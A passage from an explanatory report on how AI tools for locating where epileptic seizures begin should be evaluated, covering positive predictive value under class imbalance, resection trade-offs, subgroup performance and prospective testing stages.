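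This effect disappears when researchers test on equal numbers of SOZ and non-SOZ samples. Zhao, Sugano and Tanaka (2025), in *Cross-patient Seizure Onset Zone Classification by Patient-Dependent Weight*, used recordings from 11 patients with focal cortical dysplasia at Juntendo University Hospital in Tokyo. They took 4,640 three-second samples from each patient's SOZ and 4,640 from outside it. Their network averaged 66% accuracy on patients it had not trained on, and 77% when they gave more weight to training patients who resembled the test patient.

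If the 77% accuracy applied equally to SOZ and non-SOZ samples, the PPV on the balanced set would also be 77%. Among 100 contacts with 10 epileptogenic ones, the same error rates would produce 7.7 correct flags and 20.7 false ones, a PPV of 27%. This figure is only an illustration, because a working tool would average many samples per contact, which should remove some of the errors. Balanced samples are a reasonable way to train a model on a rare class, but accuracy and PPV from a balanced test need to be corrected before anyone reports them to a surgeon.

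### What each error costs

Abdallah, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Seizure-Onset Zone Resection on Epilepsy Surgery Outcome*, give the best available estimate of how removing more tissue affects outcome. They studied 200 patients who had SEEG and then a resection at three centres in Canada and France, 56% of whom reached Engel class I. They compared scans from before and after surgery to measure what fraction of the SOZ's volume the surgeon had removed, and how much tissue outside it. Each further 10% of the SOZ removed raised the chance of a good outcome by 3.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 6.1). Removing tissue outside the SOZ had little effect.

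On these figures, leaving half of the SOZ in place loses about 18 points, if the effect is the same at every step. Removing extra tissue brings almost no benefit. This suggests that surgeons should worry about missing part of the SOZ and should avoid widening the resection without a good reason.

The study is retrospective, so surgeons chose how much to remove. A surgeon may leave part of an SOZ because it is large or close to the speech area, and patients with a large SOZ do worse anyway. Abdallah and colleagues put the chance of a good outcome at 33% when the SOZ was widespread. In a causal model, researchers specify which factors influence which others, then adjust for the ones they measured. If the specified influences are right, the model can separate the effect of removing more tissue from the effect of having an easier kind of epilepsy. It can't adjust for unrecorded factors, such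 as a surgeon's hunch that a case was hopeless.

The finding about non-SOZ tissue also applies only narrowly to localisation tools, because it is an average over everything surgeons removed outside the SOZ, much of it healthy tissue on the way to the target. A tool that disagrees with the clinicians is meant to find the rare piece of unmarked tissue that causes seizures. The average could be close to zero even if a few such pieces exist, and the study did not test whether any software could identify them.

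Surgery can control seizures but also impair other brain functions. Operating on the temporal lobe on the speech-dominant side, usually the left, can damage memory for words and the ability to find names. Removing the hand area of the motor cortex leaves a weak or clumsy hand. Such risks already help decide who is offered an operation. Makhalova, Medina Villalon and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual epileptic patient brain modeling*, describe 53 SEEG patients in Marseille. Of these, 25 had no surgery, seven of them because of a high risk of losing some function.

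Two of Makhalova and colleagues' surgical patients show how much location matters. A 23-year-old woman had seizures from the left premotor and motor cortex. Her surgeons removed premotor tissue but spared the region around the motor strip, so they took out only 43% of the zone that clinicians had identified, and she still has seizures with jerking of the right hand. A 56-year-old man had his right anterior temporal lobe removed, along with orbitofrontal and lateral prefrontal cortex, and nine years later he was seizure-free with no functional deficit. The Virtual Epileptic Patient, the simulated-brain method from Marseille, had not flagged his orbitofrontal region. The researchers say that either the surgeon could have spared that region or the model had missed it.

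A surgeon who removed all the tissue a tool flagged could remove far more than necessary. *Simulated resections and responsive neurostimulator placement can optimize postoperative seizure outcomes* compares resections planned by an algorithm with the real ones in nine patients who became seizure-free. The algorithm's resections were larger in eight of the nine, with a median radius of 45 mm against 27 mm. A sphere with the larger radius has nearly five times the volume.

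### Why a false positive may be right after a failed operation

If surgery stops a patient's seizures, it is fair to count a flag on the remaining tissue as a false positive. After a failed operation, the flag may be correct, because some of the tissue that causes the seizures is still there.

In *Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP)*, Wang, Woodman and colleagues compared the model's output with the tissue that surgeons had removed. They used the false discovery rate (1 minus the PPV), which is the share of flagged regions that lay outside the resection. It averaged 0.028 in 12 patients who became seizure-free and 0.407 in 13 who did not. An older index, which ranks regions by how early and how strongly fast activity appears in a seizure, had a rate of 0.149 in the seizure-free group.

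Makhalova and colleagues looked at the same question in 28 operated patients, half of them in Engel class I. They counted the regions that the model flagged but clinicians had not considered epileptogenic and the surgeon left in place. There were on average 1.64 such regions per patient after failed operations and 0.07 after successful ones, or about 23 regions in total versus one.

The model flagged three regions in a 29-year-old woman with left frontal epilepsy. The surgeon removed the two that clinicians had also identified, along with some tissue that was in the way, and her seizures came back within weeks. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reports that a second operation removed the third region and that she had been seizure-free for the five months since. The paper by Makhalova and colleagues, written while the second operation was being planned,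 appears to describe the same patient. The plan also included removing two other pieces of tissue that a magnetoencephalography scan had pointed to. If the surgeon followed that plan, the result doesn't show that removing the model's region was what stopped the seizures. Five months is also a short follow-up.

The higher rate after failed operations has other possible explanations. Makhalova and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged regions may be hubs that spread seizures without starting them. The model may also be less accurate in harder cases, as the coordinates-only network was in Brno. Large resections also make the model look more accurate in cured patients, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In one seizure-free patient, the model flagged three regions and the surgeon removed 19, so all three could easily have fallen inside the resection by chance.

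The false discovery rate of 0.028 also depends on how the researchers scored the model. *High-resolution Bayesian Virtual Epileptic Patient using neural field models* (Vattikonda, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) tested a finer-grained version on 12 of the same 25 operated patients. Its PPV was 0.85 in the seven who became seizure-free and 0.58 in the other five. The study also ran the earlier model on these 12 patients, and its PPV was only 0.56 in the seizure-free ones. The study scored small patches of cortex instead of whole regions, and it treated tissue as epileptogenic if its simulated seizure began within ten seconds of the earliest. Those choices and the smaller group raised the earlier model's false discovery rate from 0.028 to 0.44.

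A developer can reasonably exclude flags after failed operations from the PPV and report them separately as unresolved, since counting them as hits or as errors would be equally unjustified. A second operation, or a seizure set off by stimulating the flagged tissue, could resolve some of them.

### Near misses

EpiiSLM's PPV rises from 0.777 to 0.978 with the three-contact margin, which allows for errors in matching scans and for contacts that pick up nearby activity.

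Both reasons are sound, but 10.5 mm is a large margin in the brain. Adding it to a spherical resection with a radius of 15 mm gives a radius of 25.5 mm and nearly five times the volume. In the Montreal patient whose seizures stopped after the removal of three cingulate contacts, flags on the next three contacts along the electrode would also count as correct. An error in matching the scans can place a spared contact inside the cavity as easily as it can place a removed one outside, but the margin corrects only the second kind of error.

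Whether the margin is fair depends on how the team will use the flags. If the team is deciding which part of the brain to investigate, a flagged contact 8 mm from the target is close enough. The margin is also fair for comparing two methods, as long as both get the same one, as EpiiSLM and the clinicians' SOZ did. If the team uses the flags to draw the edge of a resection, the margin is unfair, because the strip just outside the cavity is the tissue under dispute. *Quantification of Epileptogenic Network From Stereo EEG Recordings Using Epileptogenicity Ranking Method* reports that in five of six patients whose surgery had failed, the ranking method located epileptogenic tissue both inside the cavity and right at its border. A developer should choose the margin before seeing the results, match it to the measured error of the scans, and report the strict figure beside the lenient one.

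### Setting the threshold

A team can set a cut-off for removing tissue by weighing the benefit against the function lost. Let p be the probability that the tissue at a contact is epileptogenic, B the benefit of removing it if it is, and C the function lost by removing it whether or not it is. Removal is worthwhile when p × B is greater than C, so p has to exceed C/B, the threshold probability.

The estimate from Abdallah and colleagues gives a rough B. If an SOZ covers ten contacts that each represent the same volume, removing the tissue at each contact adds 3.7 points to the chance of a good outcome. If the flagged tissue is in the right frontal pole, and the patient and team judge losing it to be as bad as a one-point drop in the chance of a cure, the threshold is 1/3.7, or 27%. For the back of the hippocampus on the speech-dominant side, they might put the loss at three points, which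 raises the threshold to 81%. For the hand area of the motor cortex, they might put it above 3.7 points, in which case no probability is high enough to justify removing the tissue.

These judgements are invented, and the calculation assumes that epileptogenic tissue outside the SOZ would be worth as much as tissue inside it. The estimate of B is also uncertain, and across its 95% interval the frontal pole threshold runs from 16% to 83%. Still, the exercise makes the team state how much it values the tissue, and it shows that a single cut-off for the whole brain makes little sense.

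Net benefit uses the threshold probability, t, to score a whole list:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of contacts

The factor t / (1 − t) is the number of true positives that one false positive cancels. At a threshold of 20%, four false positives cancel one true positive, while at 80% a single false positive cancels four. The table applies the formula to the patient with 10 epileptogenic contacts out of 100. Tool A has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Tool B flags fewer contacts, with 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Flagging nothing scores 0 at every threshold.

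| Threshold probability | Tool A (9 true, 9 false) | Tool B (6 true, 1.8 false) | Flag every contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.080 | 0.058 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.042 | −0.80 |
| 80% | −0.27 | −0.012 | −3.50 |

Tool A is better when false positives do little harm, and Tool B when they do moderate harm. At a threshold of 80%, the surgeon is better off using neither. A tool's net benefit is positive exactly when its PPV is above the threshold, and Tool B's PPV of 77% falls just short.

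That rule shows how many false positives are tolerable, but a team needs to apply it to the PPV of the contacts on which the tool and the existing plan differ, which studies seldom report. Suppose a tool flags H1, H2, H3 and A1 in the invented patient, all correctly, plus O3, which is healthy. Its PPV is 80%, but the surgeon was already going to remove the first four because clinicians had marked them. Only the O3 flag could change the operation, and it is wrong.

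A cut-off of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 80% only if the tool's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of contacts scoring 0.8 are epileptogenic. Training on balanced samples breaks this calibration. If half the training samples are epileptogenic and the model gives a contact 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1. Among real contacts, where one in ten is epileptogenic, the same evidence gives odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. EpiiSLM's cut-off of 0.9 is not a threshold probability in this sense. Ho and colleagues chose it to favour precision, and users can change it.

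For implant planning, the threshold for flagging tissue can be low, because a false positive adds one unnecessary electrode, while a missed source can make the whole investigation useless. Bleeding inside the brain occurs in 3.9% of SEEG patients, according to the pooled studies described earlier, so if the risk is spread evenly over ten electrodes, each adds about 0.4%. A team might well add an electrode for a 10% chance of finding the source, which means accepting nine false positives for every true one. But a patient can have only so many electrodes, so a false positive may take the place of a better target.

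False positives can also lead a conference to wrongly decide against surgery, because flags in both hemispheres may persuade it that the patient has several seizure sources. Suppose 40 of the patient's electrode contacts lie in the healthy hemisphere. If errors at different contacts are independent, a tool with 90% specificity will flag at least one of the 40 in 98.5% of patients, and a tool with 98% specificity will do so in 55%. A mediocre tool therefore produces scattered flags even in a patient with a single, curable source.

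The threshold here applies to the patient's chance of being cured, not to individual contacts. If a team thinks a failed operation does a third as much harm as a cure does good, it should operate whenever the chance of a cure is above 25%. Even the 33% that Abdallah and colleagues found for a widespread SOZ is above that threshold. In the adult trial of temporal lobe surgery described earlier, 8% of patients who stayed on drugs were free of seizures that impair awareness after a year, though those patients had a different mix of epilepsies. A tool's flags would therefore justify refusing surgery only if they were strong evidence that it will fail.

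### False positives on an MRI scan

MRI lesion detectors are used before electrodes are implanted, when the threshold for acting on a flag is lowest. MELD Graph, a free program for finding focal cortical dysplasia, divides the surface of the brain into a mesh and uses a neural network to look for patches, called clusters, that resemble known dysplasias. According to the MELD Project's *MELD Graph based FCD lesion segmentation*, the program's predecessor found 67% of lesions but typically produced about two false clusters per person, which added to radiologists' workload.

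Esmeraldo, Chambers and colleagues (2026), in *Pipeline evaluation of a state-of-the-art AI algorithm*, ran the newer program on public scans of 120 patients with dysplasia and 121 people without it. It found the lesion in 82 of the patients, with 83 correct clusters and 28 false ones, a PPV of 75%. It also produced 89 clusters in the people without dysplasia, 69 of whom (57%) had at least one. One of those clusters was a real abnormality, an old stroke.

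The 75% therefore applies to people already known to have a dysplasia. Across both groups, 83 of 200 clusters were correct, or 42%. By the same arithmetic as for contacts, if only one in five people scanned had a dysplasia, these rates would give about 14 correct clusters and 63 false ones per 100 people, a PPV of 18%.

Dell'Orco, De Vita and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based detection of focal cortical dysplasia in children*, found the same pattern in 70 children in Berlin. MELD Graph's PPV was 0.86 in the 34 children whose radiologists had reported a suspected dysplasia, but over all 70 it made 24 correct detections and 25 false ones. The researchers left the 36 children with normal reports out of the PPV because, by definition, any detection in them was a false positive. That is a consistent way to measure performance on visible lesions, but a hospital would most want help with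 the scans that radiologists had called normal. A second program, 3D-nnUNet, raised false alarms in fewer of the children with normal reports (its specificity was 86%, against 47% for MELD Graph) but found the lesion in fewer of the others (53%, against 71%).

Some of the "false" detections may be lesions that radiologists missed. When the Berlin neuroradiologist rechecked the places MELD Graph had marked, two further detections looked like plausible lesions that the first reading had missed, and the researchers counted these separately. Neither fitted the child's EEG or the physical signs of the seizures, so their importance is unclear. Experts miss many dysplasias. Esmeraldo and colleagues cite a benchmark in which experts found only 49% of them. Missed lesions delay surgery, and people who have had uncontrolled epilepsy for longer tend to do worse on tests of thinking and memory.

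A radiologist can also check an MRI flag by opening the same scan and looking at the place, and often dismisses it within minutes. A surgeon can't check a flagged contact this way. Esmeraldo and colleagues traced 14 of the 89 clusters in people without dysplasia to visible errors in the software's outline of the cortex. Correcting the outline by hand reduced or removed the false clusters in three quarters of the people affected. The other false clusters mostly came from the detector itself, so a radiologist would still have to judge them one by one. A PPV of 42% is acceptable when a flag only prompts a radiologist to look again. If the PPV were 42% for contacts that a surgeon was about to remove, more than half of them would be healthy.

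## For which patients does the tool work less well?

Ho and colleagues tested EpiiSLM on ten people in Montreal. Most of its false positives seem to have come from three of them, who had a different kind of electrode from the rest.

### Electrodes

Three of the ten patients had homemade electrodes and the other seven had commercial ones. Ho and colleagues analysed the seven separately, using the version of EpiiSLM that reads the recordings without the language model. Every contact it flagged lay within the three-contact margin, and its strict PPV was 0.932. The strict PPV for all ten patients was 0.748. If the seven scored the same in both analyses, the other three averaged (10 × 0.748 − 7 × 0.932) / 3, or about 0.32. With the margin, the same calculation gives those three an average of 0.79.

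The three patients with homemade electrodes were all women, so Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of sex from that of the hardware. The patient table lists five women among the ten tested patients, so two women must have had commercial electrodes. The tool did as well in those two as in the five men, which suggests that the electrodes, rather than sex, explain the weaker results, but two women are very few.

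A hardware effect is plausible because the size and material of a contact affect how noisy its signal is and how much tissue it records from. EpiiSLM rescales each 30-second interval by its own amplitude, which removes differences in overall size but not in noise or waveform. One of its two heads scores a contact by how much its recording differs from those of normal tissue in the training data, so normal tissue recorded with an unfamiliar electrode can score as diseased. EpiiSLM might therefore perform better than its published average at hospitals that use the commercial electrodes and worse at those that use another make.

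The same caution applies to surface grids and depth electrodes. Grids lie on the crowns of the cortical folds, while depth electrodes also reach the hippocampus, the insula and cortex buried in the folds. FREEZ used only recordings from grids and strips, and EpiiSLM used only recordings from depth electrodes, so neither test shows how the tool would perform on the other kind of electrode.

### Sleep and medication

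EpiiSLM's results varied more with the patient's sleep state than with the choice of neural network. Ho and colleagues trained and tested a separate model for each state, again without the language model.

| Recordings used | Mean PPV (near misses count as correct) | Median PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Deep sleep (N3) | 0.938 | 1.000 |
| Lighter sleep (N2) | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| Lightest sleep (N1) | 0.813 | 1.000 |
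| All states together | 0.579 | 0.750 |
| Awake | 0.507 | 0.544 |
| REM sleep | 0.324 | 0.000 |

At least half the patients had no correct flag in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. A shortage of data does not explain the waking result, because most of the data came from waking recordings. Ho and colleagues suggest that waking and REM sleep are less informative because of fast activity or because the epileptic signs are suppressed.

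A study of older markers supports part of this. Zekriyapanah Gashti, Mohammadpour and colleagues (2026), in *Automated detection of circadian-dependent epileptic biomarkers for seizure localization using machine learning*, counted events in nine patients with at least a day of intracranial recording each. Spikes averaged 9.6 a minute awake and 19.3 asleep, and high-frequency oscillations that coincided with a spike rose from 2.1 a minute awake to 5.2 asleep. The plain oscillation rate barely changed (14.5 awake, 14.4 asleep), although the paper's abstract lists it among the markers that rise in sleep. In an hour of sleep after midnight, oscillations that coincided with spikes were about twice as frequent inside the SOZ as outside it, while plain oscillations were only 17% more frequent, so sleep helps some detectors more than others.

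Some patients will have little deep sleep to analyse, because age, pain, a noisy ward and sedative drugs can all reduce it. Frequent seizures reduce the usable amount further, because EpiiSLM discards the hour before and the hour after each one. A patient who has a seizure every two hours through the night, as can happen in some frontal lobe epilepsies, would have no usable recording. For other patients, a little deep sleep may be enough. With only an hour of it, the tool kept 91.9% of its full PPV on average, though the confidence interval runs from 67.8% to 100%.

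The effect of medication is harder to assess. Doctors usually reduce the dose during the recording, which can change how often spikes appear and how far seizures spread. A tool that needs one night could use the first, when the patient may still be on a full dose and recovering from the implantation. It could be less accurate on that night if the developer trained it on nights after the reduction. Ho and colleagues split their results by sex, age, epilepsy type, pathology and electrode, but not by drug dose. Hospitals chart every dose, so a developer could compare the tool's accuracy before and after the reduction in the same patient.

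### Where seizures start and how far they spread

Temporal lobe epilepsy ought to be easier for a classifier than extratemporal epilepsy. It is common, so it makes up much of training sets such as those of FREEZ and the Wisconsin study. Its source often lies in the same few structures, which is why the Brno network did so well using only coordinates. Extratemporal seizures can start almost anywhere in a much larger area of cortex, and training sets contain few examples from each location.

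Few studies compare temporal and extratemporal patients directly. Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based lateralization and localization of seizure onset in focal cortical dysplasia*, used scalp recordings of seizures from 69 patients in Seoul. Their software identified the side of seizure onset more accurately in temporal than in extratemporal cases, but they call the finding exploratory because the groups were small. The randomised trial of resections guided by high-frequency oscillations also found a difference between temporal and extratemporal patients. Of the ten patients used to test EpiiSLM, five had frontal lobe epilepsy, four temporal and one parietal. Ho and colleagues report that the margin-tolerant PPV was consistent across their subgroups of one to five patients each.

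When a patient's MRI is normal, clinicians have one less clue for placing electrodes, so the electrodes are more likely to miss the source. A tool that uses MRI findings also loses an input, and EpiiSLM's PPV fell from 0.978 to 0.950 without it. In its validation group, the MRI-based tool for children described earlier did worse on patients without a visible lesion. Shin and colleagues found no such gap. Their AUC for distinguishing temporal from extratemporal onset was 0.800 in patients whose MRI suggested a dysplasia and 0.792 in those whose MRI did not. But the second group had only four people, and the standard deviation of its AUC was 0.361, so the result is compatible with anything from chance to perfect performance.

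The extent of the seizure onset also affects the scores. EpiiSLM keeps at most the top 5% of a patient's contacts before its later steps. One Montreal patient with seizures from both temporal lobes had 115 contacts, 34 of them in the SOZ. The rule leaves about six, so the tool could find at most 18% of his SOZ, yet its PPV could still be 100%. Another patient had 102 contacts and was cured by the removal of three. The rule leaves five, so at least two would be false positives unless a later step dropped them. PPV therefore tends to overstate a tool's performance when the onset is widespread, because the tool may miss most of the abnormal tissue, and to understate it when the onset is very small.

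Background rhythms and sleep patterns change as the brain matures, so a model of normal adult cortex might treat a child's healthy rhythms as abnormal. EpiiSLM was tested on ten patients aged 21 to 53. The youngest person in the cohort, aged 14, supplied only training data, so the published accuracy doesn't measure how well EpiiSLM works in children.

### Who never reaches the test set

Ho and colleagues could score only patients who had electrodes implanted, then had a resection, and then became completely seizure-free. In Montreal, ten of the 30 patients who had a resection met that last condition. At that rate, about 12 of the 37 patients who had a resection in Barcelona would have met it, so a test of this kind would cover only about 12 of the 71 people implanted there.

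The other patients differ from that sixth in important ways. Eight of the 30 Montreal patients had gliosis, a form of scarring, but only one of those eight was in the test. Three of the 30 had epilepsy involving the insula. Surgery did not stop the seizures in any of them, so the tool's accuracy in insular epilepsy is unknown. The invented patient's seizures might also start in the insula.

Testing a tool only on patients whom surgery cured can overstate its accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a hospital implants electrodes in 100 patients, 50 straightforward and 50 difficult. The tool finds the right place in 90% of the straightforward cases and 50% of the difficult ones, or 70% overall. Surgery cures 35 of the straightforward patients and 10 of the difficult ones. A test on these 45 patients would give an accuracy of (35 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5) / 45, or 81%. But the team would mostly want advice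 on the difficult patients, for whom the tool's accuracy is 50%.

The true gap could be larger. When surgery cured a patient, the electrodes were usually near enough to the source to guide the surgeon, and a tool does better when the electrodes are near the source. The calculation leaves out patients whose electrodes missed the source and patients whom the conference turned down because nobody could find the source.

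Including patients who had no surgery requires a weaker reference standard. Shin and colleagues tested their scalp software on six such patients, with experts deciding where the seizures began. The AUC for distinguishing left from right was 0.750, compared with 0.813 in 12 surgical patients. The experts relied on a typical dysplasia on MRI and on EEG findings that agreed with it, so all six had a visible lesion and were not the patients whose doctors had struggled to locate the source of the seizures.

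Selection also begins long before implantation, because doctors refer few drug-resistant patients for evaluation, and which ones they refer depends partly on money and distance. Ho and colleagues publish each Montreal patient's age and sex, but not ethnicity or income. The Seoul table also omits ethnicity and income. There is no strong reason to expect ethnicity itself to change an intracranial recording, but ethnicity and income could matter indirectly by affecting which hospital a patient reaches, what scanner and electrodes it has, and how many years of seizures came first. Developers can't check for these effects unless they record both.

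### Language models that read seizure descriptions

Neurologists also localise seizures from what the patient feels and does during them (the semiology). For example, a rising feeling in the stomach followed by lip-smacking suggests the temporal lobe. Several groups have used language models to make the same inference. Such a tool would help to decide where to implant electrodes, and its performance by brain region is better documented than that of the contact classifiers.

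EpiSemoLLM did worse than epileptologists on seizures from the frontal lobe and insula, which Yesil (2026), in *AI Beats Neurologists at Locating Seizure Brain Origins*, attributes to the rapid and complex spread of seizures there. Its developers trained the model on descriptions from published cases and hospital records. It did better than the median of five epileptologists on 100 held-out cases, and the developers also tested it on 83 cases from a hospital in Taipei.

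*EpiSemoLLM* (Yang, Fotedar and colleagues, 2025), the developers' conference abstract, gives results by region for what appears to be the same 100-case comparison. The percentages imply roughly how many cases each region had, and these counts add up to more than 100, presumably because some patients were counted under more than one region.

| Region | Cases (inferred) | EpiSemoLLM correct | Epileptologists correct, average |
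|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 18 | 83.3% | 52.2% |
| Frontal | 28 | 60.7% | 64.8% |
| Parietal | 24 | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| Occipital | 19 | 63.2% | 60.0% |
| Insular | 9 | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Cingulate | 7 | 28.6% | 8.6% |

In this table, the model trails the doctors by only about one patient in frontal cases. It was right in 17 of 28, and one more would have matched the doctors' 64.3%. In the insula it was right in three of nine, and a fourth would have put it ahead. Its lead in temporal cases is much larger, at five or six patients out of 18. The abstract is therefore much stronger evidence that the model is good at temporal cases than that it is worse than doctors at frontal ones.

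An older general model had the opposite pattern. *Clinical Value of ChatGPT for Epilepsy Presurgical Decision-Making* compared GPT-4 with five epileptologists on 100 descriptions. GPT-4 identified 73% to 76% of frontal cases, depending on the prompt, while individual epileptologists identified 57% to 73%. However, a model can raise its sensitivity for common regions by naming them often, and GPT-4 could name several regions per case. The researchers therefore also used a score that subtracts the number of wrong regions from the number of right ones and divides by the number of true regions. If the true regions are frontal and temporal, and the model answers temporal, parietal and occipital, it scores (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5. GPT-4 averaged between −0.14 and −0.02, about the same as the epileptologists. On 852 published cases, it found 90% of the frontal sources and 3% of the cingulate ones.

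Rare regions are hard to identify partly because a symptom shows which part of the brain the seizure has reached, and the seizure may have started elsewhere. In the ChatGPT study, for example, a 14-year-old boy had seizures that stopped his speech. All five epileptologists named the frontal lobe, but only one also named the insula, where the seizures began.

The training and test cases make the imbalance worse. Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, tested eight models on 1,269 descriptions from a public database, using only cases in which surgery had stopped the seizures. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, found that the temporal and frontal lobes account for more than 86% of nearly the same dataset. They also measured data leakage like that in the contact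 classifiers. A program that copied the answer from the most similar description had a weighted F1 score of 55.7 out of 100. The score fell to 50.4 when identical descriptions were kept on the same side of the split between training and test data, and to 49.0 when descriptions from the same publication were kept together.

Some seizure locations in the hospital records may also be less certain than Yesil's phrase "surgically verified" implies. EpiSemoLLM's data include 590 records from a hospital in Taiwan. The ChatGPT study, from the same American institute, began with 590 epilepsy records from that hospital, located the seizures by combining laboratory results with epileptologists' diagnoses, and kept only 184 records. If these are the same 590 records, many of the patients may never have had the surgery that would confirm the location.

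Country and language matter more directly for tools that read written descriptions than for tools that use electrode recordings. The ChatGPT study's cases came mostly from Europe, East Asia and North America, and largely from people who could afford surgery. Sex was not recorded for about half the patients in its Taiwanese set. Dani and colleagues translated material into French, Spanish and Chinese and found that performance varied by 14.2% with language. The models did fairly well with descriptions in other languages but worse when the instructions were in another language too. Performance varied more with the length of the description (32.7%), so a patient whose doctor writes brief notes may get a different answer from one whose doctor writes a page.

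### How many patients a subgroup needs

In six of seven patients in Brno, all of EpiiSLM's flags lay near the removed tissue. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true proportion of such patients is 42% to 99.6%.

Comparing two groups takes far more patients. Suppose the tool succeeds in 90% of patients with a lesion and 70% of those without. The usual formula for the number needed in each group, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is:

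n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.7 and their average p̄ = 0.8, the result is 62 patients per group, or 124 in all. Montreal supplied ten testable patients from operations over eight years, so a study would need about a dozen such hospitals, and more if one group were rare. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% would take about 199 patients per group.

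If a tool succeeds in all five patients in one group and two of five in another, the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.17 by Fisher's exact test). It would be significant if the tool succeeded in only one patient in the second group. A report of consistent performance across subgroups of one to five patients therefore doesn't rule out a large difference between them.

Some comparisons can be made within the same patient. A developer can run the tool on recordings from deep sleep and waking hours, from nights before and after a change in medication, or with every second contact deleted to imitate wider spacing. Using each patient as their own control removes most of the variation between people. Comparisons by lobe, lesion, age or sex require different patients, and hospitals would have to pool their patients to make them.

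A developer should settle the following before seeing any results:

- The groups, and how to assign patients to them using only what the team knows before surgery. MRI status should mean the original reading, without any later revision after the pathologist has examined the tissue.
- One main comparison, or a very short list. Seven independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 30% chance of producing at least one false alarm even if the tool works equally well for everyone.
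- The measure, with its margin, and the patient as the unit of analysis. A hundred contacts from one person are not a hundred separate tests.
- The size of gap that would matter, and what the developer will do about it. If precision drops by 20 points on an unfamiliar electrode, the software could refuse to produce a list for that electrode until someone has tested it.
- An account of everyone the study leaves out, with the reason. For patients who never had surgery or were not cured, the developer can still report how often the tool gave a list and how often that list agreed with the clinicians, without counting either answer as correct.

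## What happens when such tools are tested prospectively?

Researchers have measured the accuracy of localisation tools almost entirely on patients who had already had surgery. In these tests the results have no deadline, and errors harm no one because nobody acts on the output. In a prospective test, researchers run the tool on patients whose treatment is still undecided.

Tests on past data don't show whether a result would arrive in time to be used. Suppose the invented patient has her first seizure on the sixth day of recording, and the surgeon plans to take the electrodes out on the eighth. Thermocoagulation uses those electrodes, so a score meant to guide it has to arrive within two days. Viktor Jirsa, the scientific lead of the Virtual Epileptic Patient, said in an interview in MedicalExpo's *Neuroscience* that building one patient's model takes about 48 hours, not counting the scans.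 EpiiSLM needs one or two days of computing to train on a new patient's recording. Either result would come just in time or too late for thermocoagulation, though soon enough for a resection planned weeks later. A tool used during an operation has to give its result within minutes. *Surgery with a supercomputer* (Harris, 2026) describes Dutch researchers who are using AI, augmented reality and a national supercomputer to pinpoint the source of epilepsy while the surgeon operates.

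An accurate list that arrives in time for planning may still change nothing if the team was already going to remove the tissue it flags. If the list does change the plan, past data can't show whether the new plan is better. Some cases are easier both to localise and to cure, so past successes don't show that deliberately removing flagged tissue in other patients would cure more of them.

### Four stages of evidence

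Developers can answer these questions in stages, beginning with the ones that expose patients to no risk.

1. A locked test on past data. The developer fixes the model, the cut-offs and every rule in advance, and analysts who don't know the surgical results run it on recordings it has never processed. This shows whether the accuracy survives when nobody can adjust the tool to fit the answers.
2. A silent run. A hospital runs the locked tool on each new patient and hides the output from the clinicians treating them. This shows how often the tool produces a list, whether the list is ready in time, and how often it contradicts the team's plan.
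3. A comparison of readers with and without the tool. Clinicians plan an operation from the usual evidence and then plan it again with the tool's output. This shows whether the output changes their decisions, and in which direction.
4. A randomised trial. Chance decides which patients' teams receive the output. This shows whether more patients become seizure-free, and what the extra cures cost in lost function.

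A silent run also avoids two problems with reference standards. Clinicians never see the scores, so the scores can't influence which contacts they mark or which tissue the surgeon removes. The hospital can also include every implanted patient from the first day, including those the conference later turns down for surgery.

### A detector fixed in advance

One of the most careful locked tests in this field was of a detector of high-frequency oscillations. The detector counts fast ripples that coincide with ripples during sleep and flags the channels (pairs of neighbouring contacts) with the highest rates. *Resection of high frequency oscillations predicts seizure outcome in the individual patient* (Fedele, Burnos and colleagues, 2017) tested it on 20 patients in Zurich. In all 13 who became seizure-free, the surgeon had removed everything it flagged.

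The detector predicts that seizures will return if the surgeon leaves any flagged channel in place. Its specificity is the share of cured patients for whom it predicted a cure, which was 100% in Zurich. Adding a second small study, from Geneva, lowered it to 88%.

The group then published its plan for a larger test before running it. *Protocol for multicentre comparison of interictal high-frequency oscillations* (Dimakopoulos, Gotman and colleagues, 2022) fixed the detector's settings, the rule for predicting outcome and the kind of patient to include. *Multicentre analysis of seizure outcome predicted by removal of high-frequency oscillations* (Dimakopoulos, Gotman and colleagues, 2024) reports the result. Eight centres sent recordings to Zurich, where researchers ran the detector without knowing what the surgeons had removed or how the patients had fared. The centres supplied that information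 after the analysis, and only then learned which channels the detector had flagged.

The detector gave no prediction for 14 of the 160 patients, because no channel had a consistently high rate. The other 146 divided as follows:

| | Surgeon removed all flagged channels | Surgeon left at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure-free (74) | 31 | 43 |
| Seizures continued (72) | 14 | 58 |

Of the 45 patients who had all their flagged tissue removed, 69% became seizure-free, compared with 43% of the other 101, so the detector gives some information about outcome. But 43 of the 74 seizure-free patients still had flagged tissue after surgery, so specificity was only 42%, or 39% by the paper's method of pooling the centres. It was 88% in the two pilot studies. The prediction was right for 61% of patients, while predicting seizure freedom for everyone would have been right for 51%.

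The paper also reports an AUC of 0.83 (confidence interval 0.58 to 0.97), from a curve that the researchers fitted across the centres. For a test with only yes-or-no results, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.61 from the counts in the table.

Blinding probably explains part of the fall. Most studies in an earlier meta-analysis did not blind the people analysing the recordings. In that meta-analysis, the odds of seizure freedom were 6.39 times as high when the surgeon had removed all the oscillating tissue, compared with 2.67 times in the blinded study. Pilot studies of 20 and 16 patients can also get good results by chance.

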